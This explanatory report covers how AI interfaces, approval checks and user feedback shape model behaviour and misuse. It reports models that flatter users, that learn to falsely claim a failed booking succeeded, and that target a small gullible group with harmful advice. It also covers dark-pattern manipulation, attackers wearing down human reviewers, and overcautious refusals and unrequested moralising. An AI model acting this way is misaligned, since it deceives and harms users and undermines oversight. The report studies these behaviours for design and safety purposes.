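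An experiment with 48 people showed the same pattern. Tasks took an average of 229 seconds with the scheduled checks, 13.5% less than the 265 seconds with a single check at the end. With scheduled checks, tasks with early errors took about 29% less time, but those with late errors took 4.5% more. Most participants (81%) preferred the scheduled checks.

The model can't yet guide decisions about safety, because it measures only time and assumes that people recognise an error whenever they check. That assumption was reasonable in the experiment, where six of each participant's seven tasks contained an error and people had reason to look for one. But someone approving routine commands may go weeks without seeing a dangerous one. If they would catch only one in seven, as in the tester study, extra checks help much less than the formula predicts.

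Zhou and colleagues suggest adding money and risk to the calculation and requiring a check before high-stakes actions, however reliable the agent is. Salerno and colleagues want approval requests to make the consequences clear, including whether the user can reverse them. Before the Replit agent deleted Lemkin's data, for instance, a prompt could have shown how many records the command would remove and whether a backup existed.

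## What happens when user feedback shapes the model?

When a user refuses an approval prompt, one command doesn't run. A thumbs-up on a chatbot's answer may do nothing, or it may help train the next version of the model and so affect the answers millions of other people get, and the user can't tell which from the button.

### From a click to a new version

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether it was all right to skip a friend's wedding, likes the reply and clicks the thumbs-up. The interface sends the rating and the conversation to the developer. Other behaviour can serve as feedback. If the user edits a draft, the developer has two versions and can treat the edited one as better. A longer conversation is harder to interpret, because people write again both when an answer helped and when it didn't. Developers could also train on the actions that users approve, though a tired user's approval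 is poor evidence that an action was right.

Preference data usually compares two answers, but a thumbs-up rates only one. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) used Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which is designed for single ratings, in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. This method makes a model more likely to write answers like those that got a thumbs-up and less likely to write answers like those that got a thumbs-down.

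A developer can also use ratings as one of several reward signals in reinforcement learning. OpenAI explains in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that an answer's score can reflect whether it is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it.

The result depends on how much each signal counts. Suppose an honest answer about the wedding scores 8 for quality and 5 for popularity, while a flattering one scores 6 and 9. If popularity counts for 20% of the total, the honest answer has the higher total, 7.4 to 6.6. If it counts for 40%, the flattering answer is ahead, 7.2 to 6.8, and training will push the model towards flattery.

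Much of the feedback that users give never changes the model itself:

| What the user does | What it changes | Whose answers it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Types "be more critical" in the chat | The context | The user's, in this conversation |
| Saves a memory or a personal setting | Text that the software adds to later contexts | The user's, in later conversations |
| Gives a rating that the developer trains on | The model's weights | Everyone's, in a later version |

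### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, over 24 and 25 April 2025. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The new version flattered people, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded from early usage and feedback that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, which was the quickest way to reduce the problem, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

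OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published within days, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. In a fuller account on 2 May, OpenAI said the update had combined several changes that each looked beneficial, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward signal from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that together these changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that the ratings had probably amplified the shift. Adding the ratings was much like raising the weight of popularity in the wedding example.

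OpenAI called this an early assessment. It didn't report results for the same update trained without the ratings, so we can't tell from this episode how much of the flattery the ratings caused.

OpenAI's checks on the update before release included no test for sycophancy, and its automatic tests generally looked good. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but a small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, and OpenAI decided to go ahead based on their response.

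That trial was a poor check on the training because both relied partly on thumbs ratings. If people reward flattery, their ratings will make a model more flattering during training and then make it look successful in the trial. OpenAI later said it would add sycophancy tests and let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when user trials looked good.

### Do people prefer flattering advice?

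OpenAI's explanation assumes that people tend to rate agreeable answers higher. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) tested this with advice about personal conflicts.

The researchers first measured how often 11 models, including GPT-4o and others of its generation, endorsed what a user had done. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. The researchers chose posts where the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong. The models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. In another test, users described harmful or dishonest acts, such as copying a former supervisor's signature onto a document. When the models gave a clear verdict, they endorsed the act 47% of the time.

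The researchers then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the most realistic one, 800 people each recalled a real conflict from their lives and discussed it with a model for eight turns. Some talked to a model that endorsed their actions about as often as the leading commercial models did, and the rest talked to one that disapproved.

People who had talked to the agreeable model rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and about half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. Yet they trusted the model more, rated the quality of its answers 9% higher, and rated their likelihood of returning with similar questions 13% higher.

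In the other two experiments, people imagined being in a dispute and read a single reply, and the effects on their judgement were larger. These experiments also tested two changes that a designer might hope would help. Giving the reply a neutral tone instead of a warm one didn't reduce its effect. Neither did telling people that it came from an AI, although they trusted it less than when they believed another person had written it.

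Cheng and colleagues compared approval only with disapproval, so the higher ratings may partly reflect a dislike of criticism. Their study doesn't show that people would choose flattery over a balanced answer. A balanced answer may be hard to define here, since people often took neutral replies as approval. A 9% difference is small for a single rating, but training combines many ratings, so even a slight preference can affect the model if it is consistent.

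Agreement could also be harder for users to notice than other faults. Participants often described the agreeable model as "objective" or "fair", and in one experiment flattery had a stronger effect on people who thought its source was objective. Users who believe a response is impartial have no reason to give it a thumbs-down.

### Ratings of real conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched real conversations with Claude for a more serious problem, which they call disempowerment potential. A conversation has this potential if it could distort the user's view of reality, or if the user hands over moral judgements or important personal decisions to the model. In some conversations, Claude agreed that the user was the target of a conspiracy. In others, it wrote every message to a romantic interest, including the emojis, and specified how many hours the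 user should wait before replying.

The researchers used Claude to classify 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, and 0.076% had severe potential to distort the user's beliefs. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations daily. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those about software.

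To find out how users felt about these conversations, the researchers classified more than 500,000 other conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Those with moderate or severe potential got a higher share of thumbs-up than average. This was true for distorted beliefs, moral judgements and personal decisions.

The pattern changed only when there were signs of certain kinds of actual harm. Ratings were well below average when users had acted against their own values or judgement, often by sending a message that Claude had written and then regretting it. But users who seemed to have adopted a false belief still gave more thumbs-up than average, presumably because they didn't know it was false.

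These figures don't prove that users prefer harmful answers. Each rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same person would have rated a different reply. People who ask a chatbot to judge their relationship may give higher ratings whatever it says. The classification is also approximate. More than 95% of Claude's labels were within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels, so Claude could label a conversation moderate when a person would call it mild.

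Sharma and colleagues then tested whether this apparent preference affects training. They took a preference model (also called a reward model) that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They used Claude to write 360 prompts that invite a disempowering reply, generated 32 answers to each, and used the preference model to pick the best answer from larger and larger groups.

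The proportion of disempowering answers hardly changed as the preference model had more answers to choose from. It should have risen if the model favored such answers, as users appeared to, and fallen if the model penalized them. The prompts were artificial and the grading was noisy, but in this case the preference model seems to have avoided the bias in raw ratings without correcting for it. That is better than what OpenAI described in 2025, but it gives users little protection.

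### Learning whom to mislead

Williams and colleagues had already examined what could happen if a developer trained a model directly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. They started with Llama 3 8B, a small model with safety training, and had other language models play the users. In each round, the model talked to the simulated users and was then trained on the ratings it received. The next round used the updated model.

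In one scenario, a simulated user asked for help with a booking, but the booking tool returned an error that only the model could see. Users tended to give a thumbs-down when the model admitted the error, and over several rounds the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded. Users were happy with that answer because they rated it before the trip, when they didn't yet know that the booking had failed.

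In a second scenario, people asked a therapy chatbot about harmful temptations, such as taking drugs. The researchers made only 2% of these users reward encouragement to give in, while the rest rewarded sensible advice. The model learned to encourage the 2% and give everyone else normal advice.

Such a small group can matter because a model pleases more users by treating that group differently. Out of 100 users, a model that always gives sensible advice pleases 98, one that always encourages the temptation pleases two, and one that tells the two groups apart and responds accordingly pleases all 100. In the main experiment, the susceptible users' background information hinted that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, but the result held when the researchers removed this hint.

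This kind of behaviour is difficult to detect. When only 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model scored the same as the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. A trial with ordinary users might also miss it, because the model would behave well with nearly all of them.

Williams and colleagues tested two remedies. Adding examples of safe behaviour to the training data, up to 75% of the total, did little to stop the harmful advice, but it improved the model's scores on the standard tests. Having another model remove harmful conversations before training worked better, though not consistently. In the booking scenario, the filter stopped the model from lying about the error, but the model learned to talk people out of travelling instead, for example by raising doubts about the weather in New York.

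The experiment shows what training can do if some users reward harmful answers. It can't show how many real users would, because the researchers decided how the simulated users behaved. They found similar effects with Gemma 2, including a version with 27 billion parameters, so the result isn't limited to one small model. The closest evidence from real people comes from Wen's disputed experiment, in which they accepted more wrong answers from a model trained on approval. Sharma's study makes it more plausible that some users would reward harmful answers, since some real people do seem to reward conversations that mislead them. The study found no sign that Claude had learned to identify these people, but it wasn't designed to look for one.

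### What a thumb can't express

Ratings also leave out much of what people might want to tell a developer. In *Constraining Participation*, Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024) argue that ChatGPT's feedback features collect brief, individual judgements that are easy to use in training, and discourage almost all other kinds of feedback. Users can't discuss an answer with one another before they rate it, or change a rating once they learn more. The friend who got married has no say, because only the person in the conversation can rate the answer.

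When OpenAI launched ChatGPT in 2022, it asked for reports of risks and harms, and ran a competition with prizes of $500 in credits. In 2023, clicking thumbs-up or thumbs-down opened a text box for comments. By May 2024, a thumbs-down led to a list of preset categories. Cooper and Zafiroglu think OpenAI retreated from the varied, substantial feedback it had wanted and settled for the kind it could process easily.

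The evidence about users comes from a survey of 526 people who used ChatGPT in May 2023. Of these, 76% had given a thumbs-up or thumbs-down and 63% had compared a second answer with the first, but only 29% had written a comment. Those who wrote comments mostly wanted to improve the product. Social or ethical concerns were the least common of the listed motives.

Few people learned what had happened to their comments. Of the 152 who had written one, 11% had heard back from OpenAI. 47% neither agreed nor disagreed that OpenAI had dealt with the issue they raised, as one would expect from people who had no way of knowing.

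The survey covers a narrow group of early users. More than three quarters were under 35, and 41% had already used AI or data science tools in some depth. It also can't confirm Cooper and Zafiroglu's suggestion that the buttons caused people to focus on performance, because nobody in the survey used a different design. People who rely on a chatbot to write reports may care mainly about the quality of the reports. The feedback features worked well enough for that purpose, and 95% of those who had used them found giving feedback easy.

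### Could developers ask for better feedback?

Thumbs ratings can be valuable when they point to something a developer can check, such as a wrong date. OpenAI used ChatGPT users' reports of false answers, together with additional labelled comparisons, to make GPT-4 less likely than GPT-3.5 to invent facts, though the labelled data may account for much of the improvement. A thumbs-up for wedding advice, by contrast, shows only that the user liked it.

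This is an argument for asking about specific faults. ChatGPT's categories asked about them, but only after a thumbs-down, so a user who liked being flattered would never see them. An interface could sometimes ask a question after a thumbs-up too. The agreeable replies in Cheng's study were much less likely to mention the other person in the dispute, so it might be useful to ask whether the answer had considered the friend's side. The survey in *Constraining Participation* predates the categories, and neither it nor the experiments on sycophancy tested whether such questions lead to better training data.

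Interfaces can also ask users to compare answers. By May 2024, ChatGPT sometimes showed two answers and asked which was better. Unlike the ratings of Claude, a comparison records how the user judged a reply against another they could have received. But users who like being told they are right may still pick the answer that agrees with them.

Delayed ratings are more likely to catch some harms. The traveller with the imaginary booking, for example, would rate the response very differently after reaching the airport. OpenAI said after the GPT-4o episode that it would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction, and Cheng and Sharma recommend that developers look beyond immediate approval. The low ratings from people who regretted sending a message provide some indirect support for delayed ratings. However, waiting helps only if the user discovers the mistake, and many of those who had adopted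 false beliefs apparently hadn't. None of these sources reports a trial of delayed ratings.

Personal settings could reduce flattery for users who dislike it, with no need to retrain the model. OpenAI promised to let users choose among default personalities and influence a conversation with real-time feedback. But a user who wants constant agreement could choose that too. OpenAI also found that saved memories sometimes made sycophancy worse.

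A simpler improvement would be to tell people what their feedback changed. The developer could tell a user that their report of a wrong date led to a correction, or explain why it decided against a change. Only about 17 survey respondents had heard back from OpenAI, and nearly all of them were satisfied with the response. It is not known whether such messages would encourage more careful feedback.

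Some problems need a group to discuss them, because an answer that pleases the user can harm someone else. People in a group can hear one another's reasons and change their minds, which a thumbs-up doesn't allow. Several companies have tried or funded this kind of public input. Anthropic used a public process to draft a constitution for Claude, a set of principles to guide its behaviour, and OpenAI funded research on democratic input. Meta held community forums about rules for generative AI, and Google researchers held discussions with historically underrepresented groups in the United States.

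Cooper and Zafiroglu welcome these efforts but consider them marginal compared with the buttons that most users see. Most of these efforts aim for consensus, although communities may have values that conflict, and the companies that run them have a commercial interest in reaching agreement. Participants also comment on how a model should answer, usually long after the company has decided what to build. Cooper and Zafiroglu would prefer lasting arrangements that let people in fields such as education, healthcare and journalism influence what companies use language models for. They acknowledge that someone would have to pay for this, and that developers would need a way to turn the discussions into decisions about a model.

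## How do poor interfaces lead to misuse?

In human factors, the study of how people work with machines, "misuse" means relying on a machine too much. In AI policy, it usually means using a system to cause harm, such as by running a scam. An interface can also lead people to harm themselves by mistake, as when someone publishes a private chat by clicking a button they thought would save it. A clearer label would help that person, but it wouldn't stop a scammer, who already knows what the button does.

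### Misuse, disuse and abuse

In human factors research, Parasuraman and Riley (1997) distinguished misuse of automation from disuse and abuse. Misuse is over-reliance on automation, which leads people to monitor it badly or make biased decisions. Disuse is the neglect of automation that could help. Abuse is when designers and managers automate part of a job without considering how this affects the people doing the rest. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, give examples of misuse and disuse. When the navigation system of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed, the crew didn't step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

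Parasuraman and Riley say that false alarms are a common cause of disuse, often because designers forget how rare the real problem is. Suppose one in 1,000 of an agent's commands is dangerous, and a detector flags 90% of the dangerous commands and 1% of the safe ones. For every 1,000 commands, it raises about ten false alarms and 0.9 correct ones, so about 92% of its warnings are wrong. A user may reasonably start to ignore all the warnings, including the correct ones.

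Abuse can lead to both misuse and disuse. It tends to leave people with whatever work the machine can't do, and approving an agent's commands every ten seconds is arguably such a job.

### A blank box with a human voice

One argument against chatbots is that the chat box hides their limits. Wattenberger writes in *Why Chatbots Are Not the Future* that good tools show people how to use them and how not to. Rubber gloves are obviously for chemicals and metal mesh gloves for sharp objects, but a chat box looks just like a search box or a login form. Users can type a question about a drug dose or a request for a limerick into the same box, and the answers can sound equally confident.

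Features that make an assistant seem human, such as human-looking profile pictures, typing indicators and conversational language, may also lead people to trust it too much. In *Characterizing and modeling harms from interactions with design patterns in AI interfaces*, Ibrahim, Rocher and Valdivia (2024) suggest, without testing it, that people who ask a chatbot with these features for medical advice will reveal more about themselves and question wrong answers less.

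Human-like chatbots can also benefit users. *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen et al., 2025) cites research in which human-like mental health chatbots helped people open up, comforted them, and reduced loneliness and suicidal thoughts. It also cites warnings that users may believe a chatbot has feelings or moral judgement, or turn to it instead of a qualified professional. Trust and openness therefore help users when the chatbot's advice is good but put them at risk when it is bad, and human-like features such as a typing indicator don't show users how good the advice is.

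Experiments suggest that presentation changes what people think of a chatbot more reliably than it changes what they do. In a 2023 study described by Ibrahim and colleagues, telling people that an AI system had good, neutral or evil motives changed how they saw it and interacted with it, although the model was the same. But in Cheng's experiments, an AI label lowered people's trust in flattering advice, yet neither the label nor a neutral tone weakened the advice's effect. Making a chatbot sound less human may therefore do little to prevent over-reliance. Features that look like evidence may matter more, since in Ding's 2025 experiment even random citations raised trust.

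### Publishing a private chat

In April 2025, Meta launched an AI app with a public "Discover" feed of other users' chats and images. Chats were private by default, and Quartz reported that people had to press "Share" and then "Post" to publish one. Many apparently did so without realising they were making the chat public. Engadget's *Meta warns users to 'avoid sharing personal or sensitive information'* describes public posts about bowel movements and a relative's liability for unpaid taxes. One man had added "keep this private" to his posts. According to Android Authority's *Meta AI's public feed is a gold mine of accidental oversharing* (2025), some people seemed to think the Share button saved their chats privately.

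Meta pointed out that it had deliberately added friction by making posting take several steps, but extra steps don't help much if people misunderstand what the steps will do. Rachel Tobac, a security expert quoted by Engadget, said people don't expect their chatbot prompts to appear in a social media feed, because other chatbots don't work that way.

In June, Meta added a warning that posts were "public and visible to everyone", though it seemed to appear only the first time someone shared. More than 10,000 people signed a Mozilla Foundation petition for better design. Meta responded by briefly making a warning screen mandatory, according to the petition page, *Meta* (2025). The foundation also wanted clear visual signs that a chat was going public, the phone's own sharing menu, and a message to everyone who had already posted. By June 2026 the public feed was gone, according to The Verge's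 *Meta made its own AI-generated clickbait news feed*.

ChatGPT had a similar problem. When users created a link to a chat, they saw an unticked box labelled "Make this chat discoverable", with the explanation "Allows it to be shown in web searches". The Washington Times (2025) reported that Fast Company had found nearly 4,500 ChatGPT conversations in Google's results. It isn't known how many of those people had ticked the box by mistake. OpenAI at first called the label "sufficiently clear", according to press coverage quoted in a mailing-list post, *ChatGPT users shocked to learn their chats were in Google search results* (David, 2025). OpenAI removed the option on 31 July 2025, saying that it gave people too many opportunities to share things by accident.

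Willison (2025) explains in *The ChatGPT sharing dialog* how people could misread such a short label. To understand it, they had to know that a link can be open to anyone and still be hard to find, and that ticking the box would let search engines list it. Many people also click through dialogues as fast as they can. And hardly anyone sending a chat to a friend also wants it on Google, so a user might well assume that the box did something else.

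Willison doubts that clear wording is enough, because Meta's app explained its "Post to feed" button plainly and people still published humiliating chats. But he took his screenshot in August, after those chats were reported, and he notes that Meta may have recently changed the text, so it may not show the wording those users saw. His better argument is that so few people want the option to publish their chats that it isn't worth the risk to everyone else.

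In October 2026, Meta's personal agent, Muse, had a fault that no wording would have fixed. Muse put the title of a shared chat into the chat's web address, which then appeared in searchable public records of internet addresses. IBTimes UK's *Meta's Muse AI Under Fire After Researchers Uncover 6,800 Share Links* reports that researchers at the security firm Claroc found more than 6,800 links with one query. They opened a few hundred and found a loan application and confidential business documents. Meta suspended the feature. The users had meant to share their chats, but probably only with the people they sent the link to.

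### Designs that work against the user

Poor design can also serve the company at the user's expense. A dark pattern is a design that steers people into actions they didn't intend or that aren't in their interest, such as a subscription that is easy to start and hard to cancel. Ibrahim and colleagues cite a 2023 study of ChatGPT's privacy settings. Users who didn't want OpenAI to train on their chats had to give up their chat history or find a request form through a help page, and none of the participants found the form.

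Language models can also manipulate people through what they write. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025) defines this kind of dark pattern as a manipulative or deceptive strategy carried out through conversation. It's harder to spot than a hidden button because the model can adapt it to each user and mix it with useful advice.

To help designers find harmful features, Ibrahim and colleagues reviewed 27 articles and developed a framework called DECAI, short for Design-Enhanced Control of AI systems. It borrows from control theory, the study of systems that adjust themselves using feedback. A thermostat, for example, measures the temperature of a room, adjusts the heating and measures again. In DECAI, the AI system takes the place of the thermostat and the user takes the place of the room. The interface presents the system's output and records the user's response:

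O(t+1) = f(O(t), α × I(t))

Here O(t) is the system's current output, I(t) is the user's response as the interface records it, α is how much that response counts, and f is the system's rule for choosing its next output.

One example is a video app that hides its "not interested" button. A teenager who dislikes a video may keep watching because they can't find the button. The app then records the watch time as interest and shows more videos like it. The same could happen with a chatbot if its developer counted a long conversation as a success.

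An assessor using DECAI first asks who the user is, what each feature encourages or discourages, and how this affects the user. The assessor then asks how the effect changes over repeated rounds and how often the system updates. Assessors can use DECAI to generate hypotheses, such as the one about the hidden button, but they need experiments to test them. Only about a quarter of the reviewed articles discussed long-term effects.

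### How often do models manipulate people?

Kran and colleagues measured dark patterns in conversation by testing 14 models on 660 prompts designed to provoke these patterns. Three of the models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) also judged all the answers.

| Dark pattern | What the model does | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Sneaking | Changes the meaning of a text while summarising or rephrasing it | 79% |
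| User retention | Tries to make friends with the user | 77% |
| Harmful generation | Produces harmful content, such as advice on committing a crime | 55% |
| Anthropomorphization | Presents itself as a person or as having feelings | 35% |
| Brand bias | Favours its developer's products | 29% |
| Sycophancy | Reinforces the user's opinions, even slightly dishonestly | 13% |

The average was 48%, and individual models ranged from 30% to 61%. These rates don't apply to ordinary conversations, because the prompts invited bad behaviour. In one, a user asks the chatbot to talk every day because it seems friendly. The harmful generation category also mixes manipulation of the user with misuse by the user, though leaving it out would lower the average only to about 47%. The test measures what a model writes, not why, so it can't establish Kran and colleagues' conclusion that companies explicitly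 designed some models to favour their own products.

*DarkBench+* (Liu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) tested nearly 40 newer models in Chinese and English and found an average manipulation rate of 28 to 29%. Its prompts, categories and judges differed from those in the earlier test, so the result doesn't show that models had become less manipulative. In both tests, though, models tried to befriend the user more than 70% of the time. The new benchmark also covers "credibility hijacking", in which a model displays its reasoning in a way that makes the answer look more reliable than it is. Ten reasoning models did this in about 27% of cases. A reasoning trace meant to help users check an answer can therefore mislead them about how reliable it is.

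Both benchmarks score a single reply, whereas *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models in six-turn conversations with simulated teenagers and adults. Across 48,540 conversations, the models showed helpful behaviour in 68.7% of the relevant tests but avoided harmful behaviour in only 53.1%. Because the users were simulated, these figures measure how models behave under pressure rather than how much harm people suffer.

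Another model judged these conversations too, and most of the experts who reviewed a sample agreed with it in 83.3% of cases. Some of that agreement could be luck. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, corrects for this:

κ = (agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If chance would give 50% agreement, κ is (0.833 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5), or about 0.67, which matches the published figure. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

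Human judges can also disagree about these behaviours. In *Lighting Up or Dimming Down?*, Li, Qu and Chang (2026) held 24 writing sessions with Gemini 3 Flash and then independently looked for five dark patterns. In one test, they gave the model the idea of brushing one's teeth with soda, followed by "Creative, right?" By majority vote, they found sycophancy in 22 sessions. But κ for sycophancy, which measures how much the judges agreed beyond chance, was only 0.11. This was partly because they nearly always answered yes, and two judges who each say yes 90% of the time will agree 82% of the time by chance. They also disagreed about how much agreement with the user is excessive.

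Sycophancy was the rarest pattern in Kran's test and the most common in Li's. The tests used different models, but they also defined sycophancy differently. Kran and colleagues looked for dishonesty that reinforces a user's opinions, while Li and colleagues counted excessive praise or agreement of any kind. A developer that promises a low rate of sycophancy should therefore say which definition it uses.

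### Do warnings protect people?

*AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a separate program can protect people from manipulation during a conversation. The program shows a cartoon dog beside the chat, and a second model checks each reply for dark patterns. In the experiment, 150 people planned a trip and researched a work presentation with a chatbot scripted to manipulate them.

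One group had no help. Two groups learned about dark patterns beforehand, and two got a warning whenever the program detected one. In each pair, one group only had to think about the message, while the other had to respond to it.

| Help from the program | Manipulative recommendations followed |
|---|---|
| None | 71.7% |
| Warning at the time | 53.7% |
| Warning at the time, with a required written response | 63.0% |

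Only the simple warning at the time led to a significant reduction. Requiring a response had no clear benefit, which is a reason to be careful with Mitchell's suggestion that interfaces make people explain their decisions. But with about 30 people in each group, the difference between the two kinds of warning could be due to chance. A warning is also useful only if people still accept good recommendations.

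People could flag suspicious replies, but 80% never flagged a manipulative one. Those who got the simple warning didn't report significantly more awareness than the others, so a designer who relied on a survey would have concluded that the warning didn't work. Noticing manipulation also doesn't always help people resist it. People flagged human-like behaviour more often than any other pattern, but still followed 73.3% of the recommendations that came with it.

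### Editing other people's photos

Warnings are of little use when the user wants to cause the harm. In late December 2025, the social network X made it easy for users to have its chatbot, Grok, edit images that other people had posted, without the poster's permission. Many users had Grok make sexualised pictures of women, and in some cases of children, and the results often appeared publicly under the original post.

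In early January 2026, X limited image generation in Grok's public replies to paying subscribers. After more criticism from governments and the public, X said in mid-January that Grok would no longer edit photos of real people to show them in revealing clothing, even for subscribers.

People had made such pictures with other software, but they had to find the software and upload the photo to it. On X, the photo, the tool and the audience were in one place. This probably made the abuse more widespread, but Grok also had to comply with the requests. We can't tell from this episode how much of the abuse was due to easy access and how much to weak refusals.

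In July 2026, criticism over privacy led Meta to remove a feature that let people make AI content from public Instagram posts, only days after launching it, according to MacRumors' *Meta Pulls AI Image Feature From Instagram Days After Launch* (2026). Meta said it had meant to give people control over whether others could use their content this way.

An interface that gives its user good control can harm someone else. Someone removing a stranger from a holiday photo needs a tool that changes one thing and leaves the rest alone, but the same precision makes a fake picture of a real person more convincing. The user can undo the edit, but that doesn't help the person in the picture once others have saved copies.

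### What safeguards cost honest users

Defaults inconvenience honest users the least. If a risky feature is off by default, people who never touch the setting are safe. But those who want the feature may never find it, just as most ChatGPT users didn't know about its 25 styles. Defaults also don't protect people who misunderstand the choice. ChatGPT's box was unticked by default, and people ticked it anyway. For photos, the person who could be harmed should control the setting. Letting the poster decide would be an improvement, but the poster may not be the person in the photo.

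Friction, such as an extra screen, slows every user a little each time. It can help people who would regret an action if it tells them something they didn't know, but a person who wants to make an abusive picture will just click through.

X's first response was a form of tiered access. Payment may discourage some abuse because it ties an account to a payer, but it doesn't reveal what the person wants to do, so subscribers with bad intentions keep the tool and honest users who can't afford it lose it. A company could instead check people's identity and purpose, as it might for researchers who need to study dangerous material. That is a better test, but it takes applicants time, requires them to give up some privacy, and may exclude people who don't work for a recognised institution.

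Refusals can stop even a determined user from carrying out a harmful request with that tool, but they also block honest requests that look similar. A swimwear shop, for instance, may have good reason to edit photos of its models. If harmful requests are as rare as the dangerous commands in the earlier example, and the filter is equally accurate, about 92% of its refusals will go to honest users.

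A cautious model can be a nuisance even when it doesn't refuse a request. Li and colleagues count unrequested moral lessons as a dark pattern, because these lessons push writers towards stories they didn't want. In their sessions, the user asked for a hero who realises that lying was the only way to save the day. The model moralised in five of the 12 sessions on harmless subjects, such as making breakfast, and in only one of the 12 on sensitive subjects, such as a serial killer. The samples are small, but they suggest that the model doesn't necessarily moralise more when the subject is riskier.

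The right safeguard depends on who would be harmed and whether they could undo the harm. For a user who might publish a chat by mistake, a private default and a clear warning are usually enough, and a refusal would be excessive. A refusal is easier to justify when the person at risk is in someone else's photo, because they see neither the default nor the warning. The refusal can also be narrow, so that a tool won't sexualise real people but will still remove a stranger from a holiday photo.

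## What do design guidelines and laws require?

Developers mostly decide for themselves whether a tool has a private default, an undo button or a narrow refusal. Researchers and companies have published guidelines to help them choose, and a few laws now require particular features.

### Microsoft's 18 guidelines

*Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* (Amershi, Weld and colleagues, 2019) presents 18 guidelines, developed at Microsoft from 168 recommendations in AI products, articles and research papers. The team grouped the recommendations into 35 concepts, then removed those that were too vague to design for, such as "build trust", or too specific to one kind of AI, such as "establish that the bot is not human". Eleven team members looked for examples of the remaining 20 in 13 products, then merged, split and dropped guidelines, which left 18.

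For the main test, 49 people with experience in interface design examined 20 popular products, including music recommenders, email filters and voice assistants. They found 313 cases in which a product followed a guideline and 277 in which it broke one. The team then reworded nine guidelines that had caused confusion, and 11 experts preferred the new wording for all but one.

Many of the guidelines concern legibility, control or feedback:

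| Property | Guidelines (with their numbers) |
|---|---|
| Legibility | Make clear how well the system can do what it does (2) and why it did what it did (11) |
| Control | Make the system easy to invoke (7), dismiss (8) and correct (9), and provide global controls (17) |
| Feedback from user to system | Learn from user behaviour (13) and encourage granular feedback (15) |
| Feedback from system to user | Convey the consequences of user actions (16) and notify users about changes (18) |

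Participants thought guidelines 2, 11 and 17 were relevant to most products but saw products break them much more often than follow them. So in 2019, products were already weak on legibility and on settings that apply throughout a product.

The test shows that designers can recognise the guidelines in real products, but not that people make fewer mistakes with products that follow them. Amershi and colleagues also included only guidelines that an evaluator could check by looking at the interface, and left out those that depend on how developers build the model. A chatbot with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons could satisfy guidelines 13 and 15 and still learn to flatter people.

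### What guidance for agents added

Users can't simply ignore an agent's bad decision as they would a bad song recommendation, because the agent may already have deleted a file. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a report on AI safety research with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, addresses this problem. Its companion report on agents sets out ten non-binding principles, three of which bear directly on interfaces: interruptibility, legibility and human oversight.

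The companion report describes stop controls that work outside the agent's own reasoning, and milder ways to interrupt it. A framework from IBM first slows the agent's tool use, then cuts off sensitive resources, and ends the program only in critical cases. Google Cloud recommends grouping an agent's actions so that a user can undo them all at once. For legibility, the companion report recommends telling users about important decisions as the agent makes them, because few people will search a log afterwards.

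Several companies have built similar forms of oversight into their agents. OpenAI's Operator, a browser agent, asks for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences. It works on sensitive sites such as email only while the user watches, and it refuses some high-risk tasks. Amazon's agent service can ask a person to confirm a step or hand it back so that they can change the details. LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, lets people approve, edit or reject each use of a tool.

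Singapore's government framework names four occasions for asking a person: high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour, and limits that the user has set.

Bengio and colleagues also report that this kind of oversight is becoming harder to maintain. As agents take on longer tasks, people can't approve every action. Microsoft argues that agents should refer only high-impact or uncertain actions to a person. Perplexity and Anthropic warn of approval fatigue, and Google DeepMind researchers expect attackers to exploit it by wearing reviewers down or showing them harmless-looking summaries.

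The report favours "graduated autonomy", in which an agent that proves reliable needs fewer approvals. This would mean fewer approval prompts, but it relies on evidence about the agent, not its supervisor. As an agent's errors become rarer, it could be given more freedom while its supervisor gets worse at catching the remaining ones. Bengio and colleagues call for research on how oversight changes once people use agents in real work.

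### Which systems does Article 14 cover?

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight, but only for "high-risk" systems. One group is systems for uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which according to the National Law Review include employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. The other is AI in products, such as many medical devices, that already need an outside safety assessment under the laws listed in Annex I.

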